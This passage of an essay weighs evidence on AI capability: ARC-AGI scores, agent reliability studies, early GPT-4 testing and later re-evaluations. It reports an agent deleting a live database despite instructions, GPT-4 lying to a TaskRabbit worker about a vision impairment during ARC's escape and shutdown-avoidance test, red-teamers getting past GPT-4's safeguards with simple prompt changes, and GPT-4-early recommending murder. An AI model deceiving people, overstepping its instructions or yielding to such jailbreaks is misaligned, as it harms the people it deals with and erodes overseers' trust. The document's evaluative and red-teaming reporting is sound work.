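So far the example assumes that the engineer sees the result whether it is good or bad. People who learn about AI from announcements usually don't see the failures. Suppose a company tries 20 such tasks, keeps quiet about the failures and announces a success. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 96% if danger is near, but also 64% if danger is far. The announcement should raise the probability that danger is near to only 60%, compared with 75% for a success on a task chosen in advance. If the company tried 50 tasks, the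 announcement should raise it to only 52%, making it about as uninformative as a failure.

A mild version of this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. Many outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did this too. In a fair comparison, using the standard set-up for both models, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, so the selective reporting exaggerated a change that was real and large.

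People can misread even a fully reported success. Yudkowsky points out that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people thought that only a fairly general intelligence could win the world chess championship. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that a computer could win at chess without general intelligence. In the example above, the chance of success if danger is far may therefore be higher than 0.05. If it is 0.10, the probability that danger is near would rise to 60% after the success.

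### What happened to the ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the first set of puzzles, was designed partly to defeat systems that rely on brute-force search. In one puzzle, the solver must crop a grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025 the best AI models, including o3, scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues regarded any score below 5% as noise.

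By late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and 54% with extra software that made it check and revise its answers. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026, 14 months after o3's 3%. The three versions of the test have followed a similar path, and each has gone faster than the one before:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 88% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
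| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.43% (spring 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The early figure for ARC-AGI-3 is GPT-5.5's score, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. All three rows simplify the comparison somewhat, because the conditions were not always the same.

In the spring of 2026, as in 2020, AI systems failed at puzzles that ordinary people could solve, but the puzzles were different. Each time AI systems mastered one set, Chollet and his colleagues made another that the systems failed. An engineer who said in each of those years that AI "still can't do things a child can do" would have been right every time but would have missed almost all of the change.

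People who study AI failures for a living also misjudged which ones would last. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that an AI able to solve a game would still need many more moves than a person to work out the rules. In the set-up with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median human solver on 96% of levels.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious doubt about how far scores on the first two tests reflect general ability. While Gemini 3 was working on a puzzle it saw only as grids of numbers, its written reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although nobody had told it which test it was taking. Its training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. The paper's authors think this helps models solve new puzzles of the same kind, but they can't say by how much. The 92.5% score therefore doesn't show that AI had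 nearly caught up with people at reasoning in general. Chollet and his co-authors also don't regard any of the tests as a test for AGI, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

Even with a generous discount for this, the record counts against the premise that missing abilities stay missing. But ARC is well known because its scores rose sharply, so judging the premise by ARC alone would mean reporting successes selectively.

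### The failures that stayed

The best evidence on the other side is about reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, taking actions such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

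They found that over 24 months, agents' abilities improved rapidly but their reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on simulated customer service and barely on a set of more open-ended research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could still worsen the performance of many of them. Surprisingly, they handled broken tools better than reworded requests.

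These results depend on how the researchers defined reliability. On one of their main measures, an agent that succeeds on a task with frequency p gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, it becomes far more useful, but its consistency score drops from 1 to 0.36. Measured reliability can therefore stay flat while the amount people can get done with agents rises steeply.

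Some failures declined. Newer models judged their average chance of success more accurately, and the most capable ones broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often. On the open-ended tasks, though, they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

There is less good evidence about invented facts, probably the failure that ordinary users know best. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category covered invented facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. The finding shows the problem hadn't gone away, but it can't show whether models invent facts less often than they used to, because people may be asking them harder questions and relying on them more.

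### Does unreliability limit the harm?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study, think failures like these will slow AI's effects. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and adapting to them. A model can do well on tests long before anyone can trust a product based on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

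This argument can hold despite the ARC results because it requires only that reliability lag behind ability, even if systems gain the abilities they now lack. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent. Someone who checks the agent's work can catch the errors, which is why unreliable coding assistants have still become popular. When an agent works alone, no one is there to catch them. The reliability study gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may make it a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person.

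Developers also need time to find the errors. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can improve them. Collecting those failures takes time (self-driving cars took decades), and people may not want to be the test subjects.

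AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. One weakness in the case for slow adoption is that it is based on careful customers, such as a hospital that may wait years for evidence that a system is safe. An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it exists, and a criminal has no reason to wait for certification.

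Unreliability also does much less to prevent harms that need only one success. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though a business would never accept a tool that failed so often. Inconsistency even helps the attacker. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, even though it would be useless to an airline because it gets five tasks out of five right only 3% of the time.

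Some failures are harmful in themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are benign but a few are catastrophic, in the engineering sense rather than the sense of mass death. For example, an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An average failure rate is little guide to how bad the worst failure will be.

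But repeated attempts help only if each one takes little time and material, if the failures don't alert anyone, and if the attacker can tell when one has worked. The attempts must also be able to fail for different reasons, because if a model lacks knowledge that every attempt requires, 300 attempts will all fail. Breaking into computers often meets these conditions, since a program can try again in seconds and can usually detect when it has got in. Making a dangerous pathogen mostly doesn't, because each attempt takes time and materials and the result is hard to check.

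The same difference helps show which of today's failures are likely to last. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI could already reliably automate tasks where the training data covers the necessary knowledge and the system can check its answers. Software largely fits that description, so a model's failure to break into a computer this year is poor evidence about what models will be able to do in two years. A failure at laboratory work is probably better evidence, as long as experiments remain slow and their results ambiguous.

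## What did people who used GPT-4 before its release conclude?

One unexpected success can change a person's view of AI as much as a long run of failures. GPT-4 was such a success for a small group of people in 2022. OpenAI finished the language model's initial training in August 2022 and released it to the public on 14 March 2023. In between, the company tested the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and let selected outsiders try it.

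These outsiders had little to compare GPT-4 with. ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022, and the language models commercially available that summer often needed carefully worded prompts to do what a user wanted.

They also didn't all use the same version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks, describes a version called GPT-4-early that could follow instructions but had very few safeguards. The public version, GPT-4-launch, had more training to make it more helpful and less harmful. People who tried the model in 2022 used GPT-4-early or one of several versions between the two.

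### Hoffman's joke and Gates's exam

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was one of OpenAI's original funders and sat on its board. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI*, an extract from his book, he says his "AHA!" moment came in July 2022, when he asked GPT-4 how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. OpenAI says training ended in August 2022, so he either used an unfinished version or has the month wrong.

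Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had been meeting with OpenAI since 2016. *The Age of AI has Begun*, his March 2023 essay reprinted by SHRM, describes how he challenged the company in mid-2022 to train an AI that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam without specific training on the questions. He chose this exam, which American students take for university credit, because he thought it tested critical thinking as well as memory. He expected the challenge to take two or three years, but OpenAI invited him back that September. He watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and then write answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it the top mark. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

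Gates concluded that he had seen "the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface", according to Zee News. The graphical interface let people control a computer by clicking on windows and icons instead of typing commands. This was high praise from Gates, whom GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* describes as one of the pivotal figures in the interface's rise.

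Gates's test was better evidence than most demonstrations because he chose the task in advance and had a specific expectation of how long success would take. But OpenAI ran the test, and Gates could not check how much similar material was in the model's training data. Watching a demonstration also gave him much less familiarity with the model than weeks of use would have.

The result amazed him, but it didn't make him afraid of losing control of AI. In the same essay he wrote that AI might one day decide that humans were a threat, but that this problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. He thought that "strong AI", meaning AI that can learn anything a person can, could be a decade or a century away, and that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought it substantially closer. He has since become more worried. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as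 saying that AI developers were "full speed ahead and hoping that the good outweighs the bad".

### Unicorns, eggs and rhyming primes

Some researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, got access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. On Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Frontiers*, this access was described as an "extraordinary privilege". Sébastien Bubeck, who led the company's research group on the foundations of machine learning, tested the model with more than a dozen colleagues. They published their findings in March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

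Researchers normally test a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck's team thought they would learn little about GPT-4 from benchmarks. OpenAI had not told them what was in the training data, so they had to assume that it might include any published question and its answer. Instead, they invented tasks that they thought nobody had written down before, and asked follow-up questions to see whether the model understood its own answers. They compared this approach to the methods of psychology.

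In their best-known test, Bubeck and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in scientific papers. Their version of the model could process only text, so it had to infer where a horn goes from written descriptions and code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The team repeated the request three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the unicorns got better. They also deleted the lines of code that drew the horn, altered the rest, and asked the model to put the horn back. The model put the horn in the right place, which would be hard to do by copying a memorised drawing. Bubeck later said in a talk that the unicorns got worse again as OpenAI trained the model for safety.

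To test physical common sense, the researchers also asked for a way to pile up a laptop, a bottle, a book, a nail and nine eggs so that nothing would fall over. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square to spread the weight of the laptop on top. ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

The team also asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line of the proof rhyming. The proof is over two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, but putting it into verse while keeping the argument valid requires a combination of skills that was much less likely to appear in the training data.

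"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claims that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The paper also reports many failures, which support the word "incomplete." For example, the model gave 88 as the answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92, but got 92 when it wrote out the steps. It planned poorly when a task required it to know the end of an answer before starting. It also could not learn from experience, since each new conversation started from the same point.

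Bubeck's team also admits that its method is "somewhat subjective and informal" and may not satisfy the standards of scientific evaluation. The team chose the tasks, judged most of the answers and picked which ones to print. Other researchers could not repeat the work because the version of GPT-4 that the team tested was never sold.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, spent the same months testing the model on medicine. Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) report in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90% of a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. They also gave it a transcript of a doctor's conversation with a patient, and it wrote a good medical note. But the note included a body mass index that had no basis in the transcript. When they gave the note and the transcript to GPT-4 in a separate session,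 it spotted the unsupported figure.

Lee and his co-authors concluded that doctors and patients would use systems like GPT-4 more and more, and that somebody would have to check the output. They worried that a mistake stated confidently could harm a patient, and they did not discuss whether people could lose control of AI.

### Two months with an unfinished model

Nathan Labenz probably spent more time with early GPT-4 than anyone else outside OpenAI. He co-founded Waymark, a company whose software makes video ads, and had recently stepped down as its chief executive to work on AI full-time. Waymark was a small OpenAI customer that often sent useful feedback, so it got into a customer preview of the new model in late August 2022. Labenz describes the testing in most detail in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive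 Revolution, from two weeks after the model's public release.

Nathan Labenz writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) that OpenAI's email reached him in bed at midnight, and he got up to try GPT-4. Within hours he had told OpenAI that it was "a paradigm shifting technology". By 1:11 am he was thinking about universal basic income.

After the first night, Labenz tested the model for two months, at about 80 hours a week, which is stronger evidence than his initial excitement. He knew that language models make things up and that he would not notice this in fields he knew little about. So he replayed consultations he had already had with professionals, such as a doctor and an immigration lawyer. He played himself, the model played the professional, and he compared its advice with the advice he had paid for.

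One of these scenes was about a blob that a dentist had once stuck to the back of one of Labenz's teeth. According to the model's reply, this did not sound like standard practice. The reply listed some things the blob might be and included the fact that dentists often harden one such material with ultraviolet light. This reminded Labenz of the light, which he had not mentioned. The model then recommended nearly the same treatment that a second dentist had given him.

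After dozens of such tests, Labenz called the model "human-level, but not human-like". By "human-level" he meant that it could do routine professional work about as well as the people he would otherwise have hired. OpenAI had told its testers not to run benchmarks, but he also tried individual questions by hand. At least twice that autumn, researchers published a test that AI systems failed, and he found that GPT-4 could answer the questions he tried.

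In a message to OpenAI, he guessed that the model could do almost any mental task that 80% of people can do, and that it would compete for work with most of the other 20%. But he said it often turned out to be "a total bullshitter" to the one person in a thousand who extends human knowledge. He suspected that OpenAI's staff were all in this group and noticed mainly the failures, which could explain why they seemed less impressed than he was. They gave him a different explanation, which was that earlier models had also looked like a big deal to them but customers had not found much use for those.

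Labenz also tested whether the model could get out of control. It could process only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, so he wrote a program that let it run code and hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. The model understood this setup immediately but kept making small mistakes. Shortly after Queen Elizabeth II died, he asked whether she was still alive. The model found the right news pages, searched them for one exact phrase, did not find it, and concluded that she was alive. It then checked and approved this answer. Labenz decided that GPT-4 was not capable enough to escape human control and was probably safe to release.

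### What alarmed him

The model's obedience worried Labenz much more than its intelligence. OpenAI had used RLHF to make GPT-4-early as helpful as possible, and it would help with anything, including plans for violence. In one conversation, he played someone desperate to slow AI progress. The model first suggested harmless steps, such as raising awareness, but eventually recommended murdering particular people in the field. Its training had not taught it to treat this request differently from any other.

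By itself, this showed only that OpenAI had not finished its work. The company told Labenz that this was not the final version, and it had hardly begun to train the model to refuse. The more worrying evidence came late in the project, when OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version that was supposed to reject harmful requests. It rejected the bluntest ones, but Labenz got around the safeguards within minutes with very simple changes to his prompts. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce it, so he sent them screenshots.

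By then he had joined OpenAI's red team of outside testers. He asked the staff who ran it whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4, and what it would do if later, more powerful models were just as hard to control. They were friendly but would not tell him anything. He told them that he supported the release because he expected its benefits to far outweigh its harms, but he warned that without better safeguards, the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

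Labenz then asked some friends in AI safety research what to do, and they sent him to OpenAI's board. At the end of his two months, he spoke to a board member who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good but had never used it. She said she was confident she could get access if she wanted to. Labenz could hardly believe it, and he urged her to try the model herself and find out whether the company's safeguards were keeping up with its models' abilities. He told the story a year later to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast.

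Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders, which another tester had reported to the company. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

Only Labenz has told this story, and he admits he has recalled the conversation so often that his memory of it may have changed. He also published it days after the board had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that journalists who had looked into the dismissal said it was not about safety. The story is also about only one director, and another, Hoffman, said he had been using the model since July.

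Labenz's alarm was partly about weak safeguards, and it is more credible because it lessened when they improved. At the end of November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and he immediately tried his old red-team prompts on it. People could still get around its safeguards, but doing so now took some effort and creativity. He called this a "major positive update" and emailed OpenAI to say so.

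Labenz's remaining concern was how GPT-4 responded to a prompt he had written during the red-teaming. The prompt told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information and openly described this as a crime. He said it worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023, when a new version refused it but still complied if he asked more subtly.

### Other testers, other worries

OpenAI says it worked with more than 50 outside experts. Labenz counted only about 30 people on the red team and thought half of them were active, though he may not have seen everyone. For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts. The experts had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those she interviewed got about $100 an hour. Labenz took no money and worked for two months, or roughly 640 hours, which is 16 times the 40-hour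 maximum she reported.

The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* mentions that Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had early access to the model as a paid tester. He connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and got it to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and a place that could make it. He told Murgia that the model would help everyone do chemistry faster, but there was a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry".

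This seems to conflict with OpenAI's System Card, which reports that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White's extra tools may explain part of the difference. Suggesting a compound is also much easier than producing one that works. OpenAI's testers found that the model's answers about weapons were often too vague to use or contained errors that could derail an attempt, although the model saved them hours of searching.

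Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was worried about connecting AI models to outside services in general. OpenAI had just introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services to do things like book a table. Hendrycks said this could lead to a world where humans were "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could get into someone's bank account or send the police to their house. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who studies how to evaluate AI, had a similar concern. He found GPT-4 limited because it couldn't learn or remember, but thought internet access could make it very powerful.

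Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology's effects on democracy, thought the red teaming was too narrow. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he said that red teaming mostly protects the system, but GPT-4 could damage things outside it, such as public trust. A company can train its model to refuse requests for fraud, but banks and newspapers would still have to cope with whatever got through. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people use the new technology to build defences for the institutions it threatens, ideally before its release. He also wanted randomly chosen citizens to help decide what companies should release.

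Other testers worried about harms that were already visible. Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that when he asked about particular groups, the model sometimes answered "like a white person talking to me".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, ran the most direct test for loss of control. Like Labenz, ARC let GPT-4 run code and delegate to copies of itself, and checked whether the model could make money, copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown. ARC found that the model could do parts of this but was ineffective at the task as a whole. In one test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker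 jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC could not train the model further for the task or test the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

The testers mostly worried about the subjects they already worked on, as one would expect, since OpenAI picked most of them for their experience in areas it considered risky. OpenAI admits in the System Card that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, usually with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thinks this probably influenced which risks the testers noticed and how they interpreted them, and that it gave extra weight to the concerns of academics and AI companies. Many testers may therefore have mentioned a danger only because OpenAI had recruited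 many specialists in it.

### Capability, control and direction

People who used GPT-4 before its release judged how capable it was, how well OpenAI controlled it, and where the technology was heading. These are different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Early users agreed most about GPT-4's capability. Gates, Bubeck's team, Lee and Labenz used different methods, but all thought it was far better than anything before it. However, Labenz recalls another red-team tester reporting "No improvement over GPT-3", the model from 2020. He thought such testers were using GPT-4 badly, because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step before answering. He was probably right, since he could often show them a prompt that worked better. An enthusiast who keeps rewording a request until it succeeds will overestimate how well the model works for everyone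 else, but will also find abilities that a casual tester misses.

Testers' judgments also depended on the field. Cybersecurity experts hired by OpenAI found that the model could explain some software weaknesses but was poor at exploiting them, and that existing tools were better at several parts of an attack. They were comparing GPT-4 with the best tools in their trade, while Labenz was comparing it with an ordinary visit to the doctor.

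Which version each person used explains most of the disagreement about control. Labenz was describing GPT-4-early when he called the model "totally amoral". Maarten Sap, an expert on offensive language in AI systems, told Murgia that OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, was surprised at first by the detail of the model's guidance on cyberattacks, but she and other security testers saw its answers become much safer over the following months. OpenAI says the launch version was significantly safer, but that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases".

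Labenz's more general conclusion from the early version was that a model's abilities and its good behaviour come from separate work. His experience supports this well, since GPT-4-early was already about as capable as the public model and most of the restraint came later. People who had only used ChatGPT could easily have assumed that a capable model behaves well by default.

Early access helped least in judging where the technology was heading. Labenz thought it unwise to build anything much more powerful until people understood what they had, and said we should "enjoy our AI servants before we try for AI scientists". Gates was just as impressed but saw no new urgency about losing control of AI. Bubeck and his colleagues suggested that giving such models more ability to act on their own was a promising direction for research, though they said it would require great care. None of them had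 seen the next model. They had seen one large step, from the previous model to GPT-4, and Labenz had also seen a few months of OpenAI's safety work from the outside.

Some of the difference probably came from what they believed before they started. Labenz had been reading Yudkowsky for 15 years, and Hendrycks already ran an organisation devoted to reducing large-scale risks from AI. Labenz said that Yudkowsky's writing was one reason he tested whether the model could work around its limited memory.

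## How well have the early judgments of GPT-4 held up?

The first objections to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" came within a day of its publication. The scientist and author Gary Marcus called its main claim silly, because it was so open to interpretation that someone could describe a calculator as an early, incomplete AGI. His more serious complaint was that outsiders couldn't check for memorised answers, because OpenAI kept the training data secret. Marcus also relayed a warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. A test first tried on GPT-4 might therefore be in the next version's training data.

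Marcus had a low opinion of the model but was still worried. He thought Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing powerful but unreliable systems that nobody else could examine, and that people should consider shutting the projects down if the companies didn't become more open.

Some early users of GPT-4 criticized the paper. Maarten Sap, who had tested the model for OpenAI, saw the paper as a prime example of companies using research papers for publicity, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities*.

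Bubeck agreed with the critics that contamination, which is when test questions turn up in the training data, was a serious problem. He said on Microsoft Research's podcast that GPT-4 could reproduce a code that Google had hidden in BIG-bench, a collection of benchmarks, so that researchers could tell whether a model had seen it. His team's solution was to invent new tasks. That is reasonable for the unicorn task, since hardly anyone draws unicorns in code, but weaker for tests of physical or social common sense, which resemble a lot of ordinary writing.

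### Changing the question

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, pointed out that people who can answer a question can usually answer a close variant of it, but AI systems sometimes can't. She gave GPT-4 her own version of the stacking puzzle, with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 proposed balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. This shows that one good answer about eggs was poor evidence of a general grasp of how objects behave, but not how often GPT-4 would fail, since Mitchell hand-picked her example just as the Microsoft team had.

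Mitchell had also reworded an exam question that ChatGPT had answered perfectly, and got an incoherent reply. A commenter on Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, tried her wording on GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. Someone in the discussion guessed that OpenAI had added the rewording to the training data. Nobody outside the company could check this, which was the difficulty Davis had described.

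Comparisons across many questions are more informative. Mitchell reports that on one coding benchmark, GPT-4 did substantially better on problems published before 2021 than on later ones, which were much less likely to be in its training data. Memorised answers are the more natural explanation, though the later problems might have been harder. OpenAI had checked whether test questions were in the training data by searching for matching text, which misses questions with slightly different wording.

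Bubeck also said on the podcast that he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, from an adult's. Part of his evidence was thoughtful advice it had given him about an argument with his wife. Another researcher tested a similar claim by giving the model 40 tasks that psychologists use with children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what someone who reads the label will believe is inside. GPT-4 solved nearly all of them. But researchers later repeated the tests with systematic changes and concluded that GPT-4 and other models relied on "shallow heuristics". The advice Bubeck received may well have been good, but his comparison with an adult did not hold up.

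### Better than which lawyers?

The legal technology company Casetext and several academics had GPT-4 take the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored better than about 90% of test-takers. OpenAI made much the same claim when it released the model.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that this percentile was too high. It came from people who sat the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Tech Brew (2024) and Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) give some of his estimates for other groups, and Martínez adds a comparison with people who passed:

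| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July takers | 69th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Nobody disputes that GPT-4's score of 297 was high enough to pass, so the early claim that it could pass the bar has held up. Whether it beat nine in ten candidates depends on which candidates it is compared with. GPT-4 was weakest on the essays, which are probably closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions.

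Labenz's "human-level" has the same problem, since people differ so much. The term also encourages readers to infer that a system skilled at one task will be skilled at similar ones. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, that inference often works for people but not for AI systems. Examiners rely on it when they license lawyers based on a two-day exam.

Labenz's high opinion of GPT-4 as a doctor had some support. When he retold the story on 80,000 Hours, he cited a preprint from Harvard Medical School about a version of GPT-4 that could read images. On 934 image cases from a medical journal, the model did better than the people who had answered them, except in radiology, where it equalled them, but it missed some obvious diagnoses. For the journal's cases, somebody had already collected the evidence and posed the question, which is a large part of what a doctor does.

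### The length of task a model can finish

Most jobs involve steps that depend on earlier ones, unlike exam questions, which stand alone. METR's 50% time horizon is meant to measure how well AI systems handle such work. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a script. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers averaged the successful times. Then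 AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using a larger set of 228 tasks, gives the launch version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9). Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than for 50%. If GPT-4's was five times shorter, the curve implies about an 8% chance of completing a one-hour task and just over 1% for an eight-hour task.

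The 3.5-minute estimate is imprecise. The older set of tasks had given 5.4 minutes, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of statistical method.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model could therefore have a much longer horizon within that range, so it would mean little if GPT-4's true horizon were 10 minutes.

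"Human time" also depends on who does the task. When METR used some of its own programming work as a test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The measure also covers only work that a computer can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* notes that some things people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. So a 3.5-minute horizon doesn't mean GPT-4 could only give medical advice that a doctor could produce in 3.5 minutes.

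### What is left of "human-level" and "sparks"?

The early judgments were most clearly wrong about programming, because that is what METR mostly tested. Bubeck called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding". It had outscored every human user of a practice website in mock interviews for a job at Amazon. But interview problems are short and self-contained, and people discuss them widely online. When METR gave the released model tasks that required it to act on its own, it succeeded about half the time on those that take a professional three or four minutes. Bubeck's team had used an earlier version that may have been somewhat better, though hardly by enough to explain the gap between his claim and METR's results.

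Bubeck also said it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4, because interviews designed for people don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. That caution has held up much better than the description "superhuman".

Bubeck also described GPT-4's weaknesses well. He said that it couldn't plan ahead, and that once it made a mistake, it treated the mistake as true and kept trying to justify it. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version. The most common failure, in 12 runs, was repeating an action that hadn't worked. The model gave up too early in eight, reasoned or calculated wrongly in six, and planned badly or chose the wrong tool in four. Later models largely overcame the weakness Bubeck had noticed. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, repeated failed actions in only two of 32 failed runs, even though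 it was failing at harder tasks.

Nathan Labenz's "human-level" is a fair description of GPT-4's single answers to routine professional questions, but it is wrong as a description of a worker. He even told OpenAI that it had "created Superintelligence" for more than 80% of people, yet in his own test GPT-4 failed to check whether a queen was still alive, which most adults can do. The short time horizon METR measured does support his conclusion that GPT-4 couldn't escape human control. This measurement is especially useful because it covers the launch version, which ARC had not been able to test before the release. Labenz also said the model produced no "Eureka" moments, and nothing in the later evidence contradicts him.

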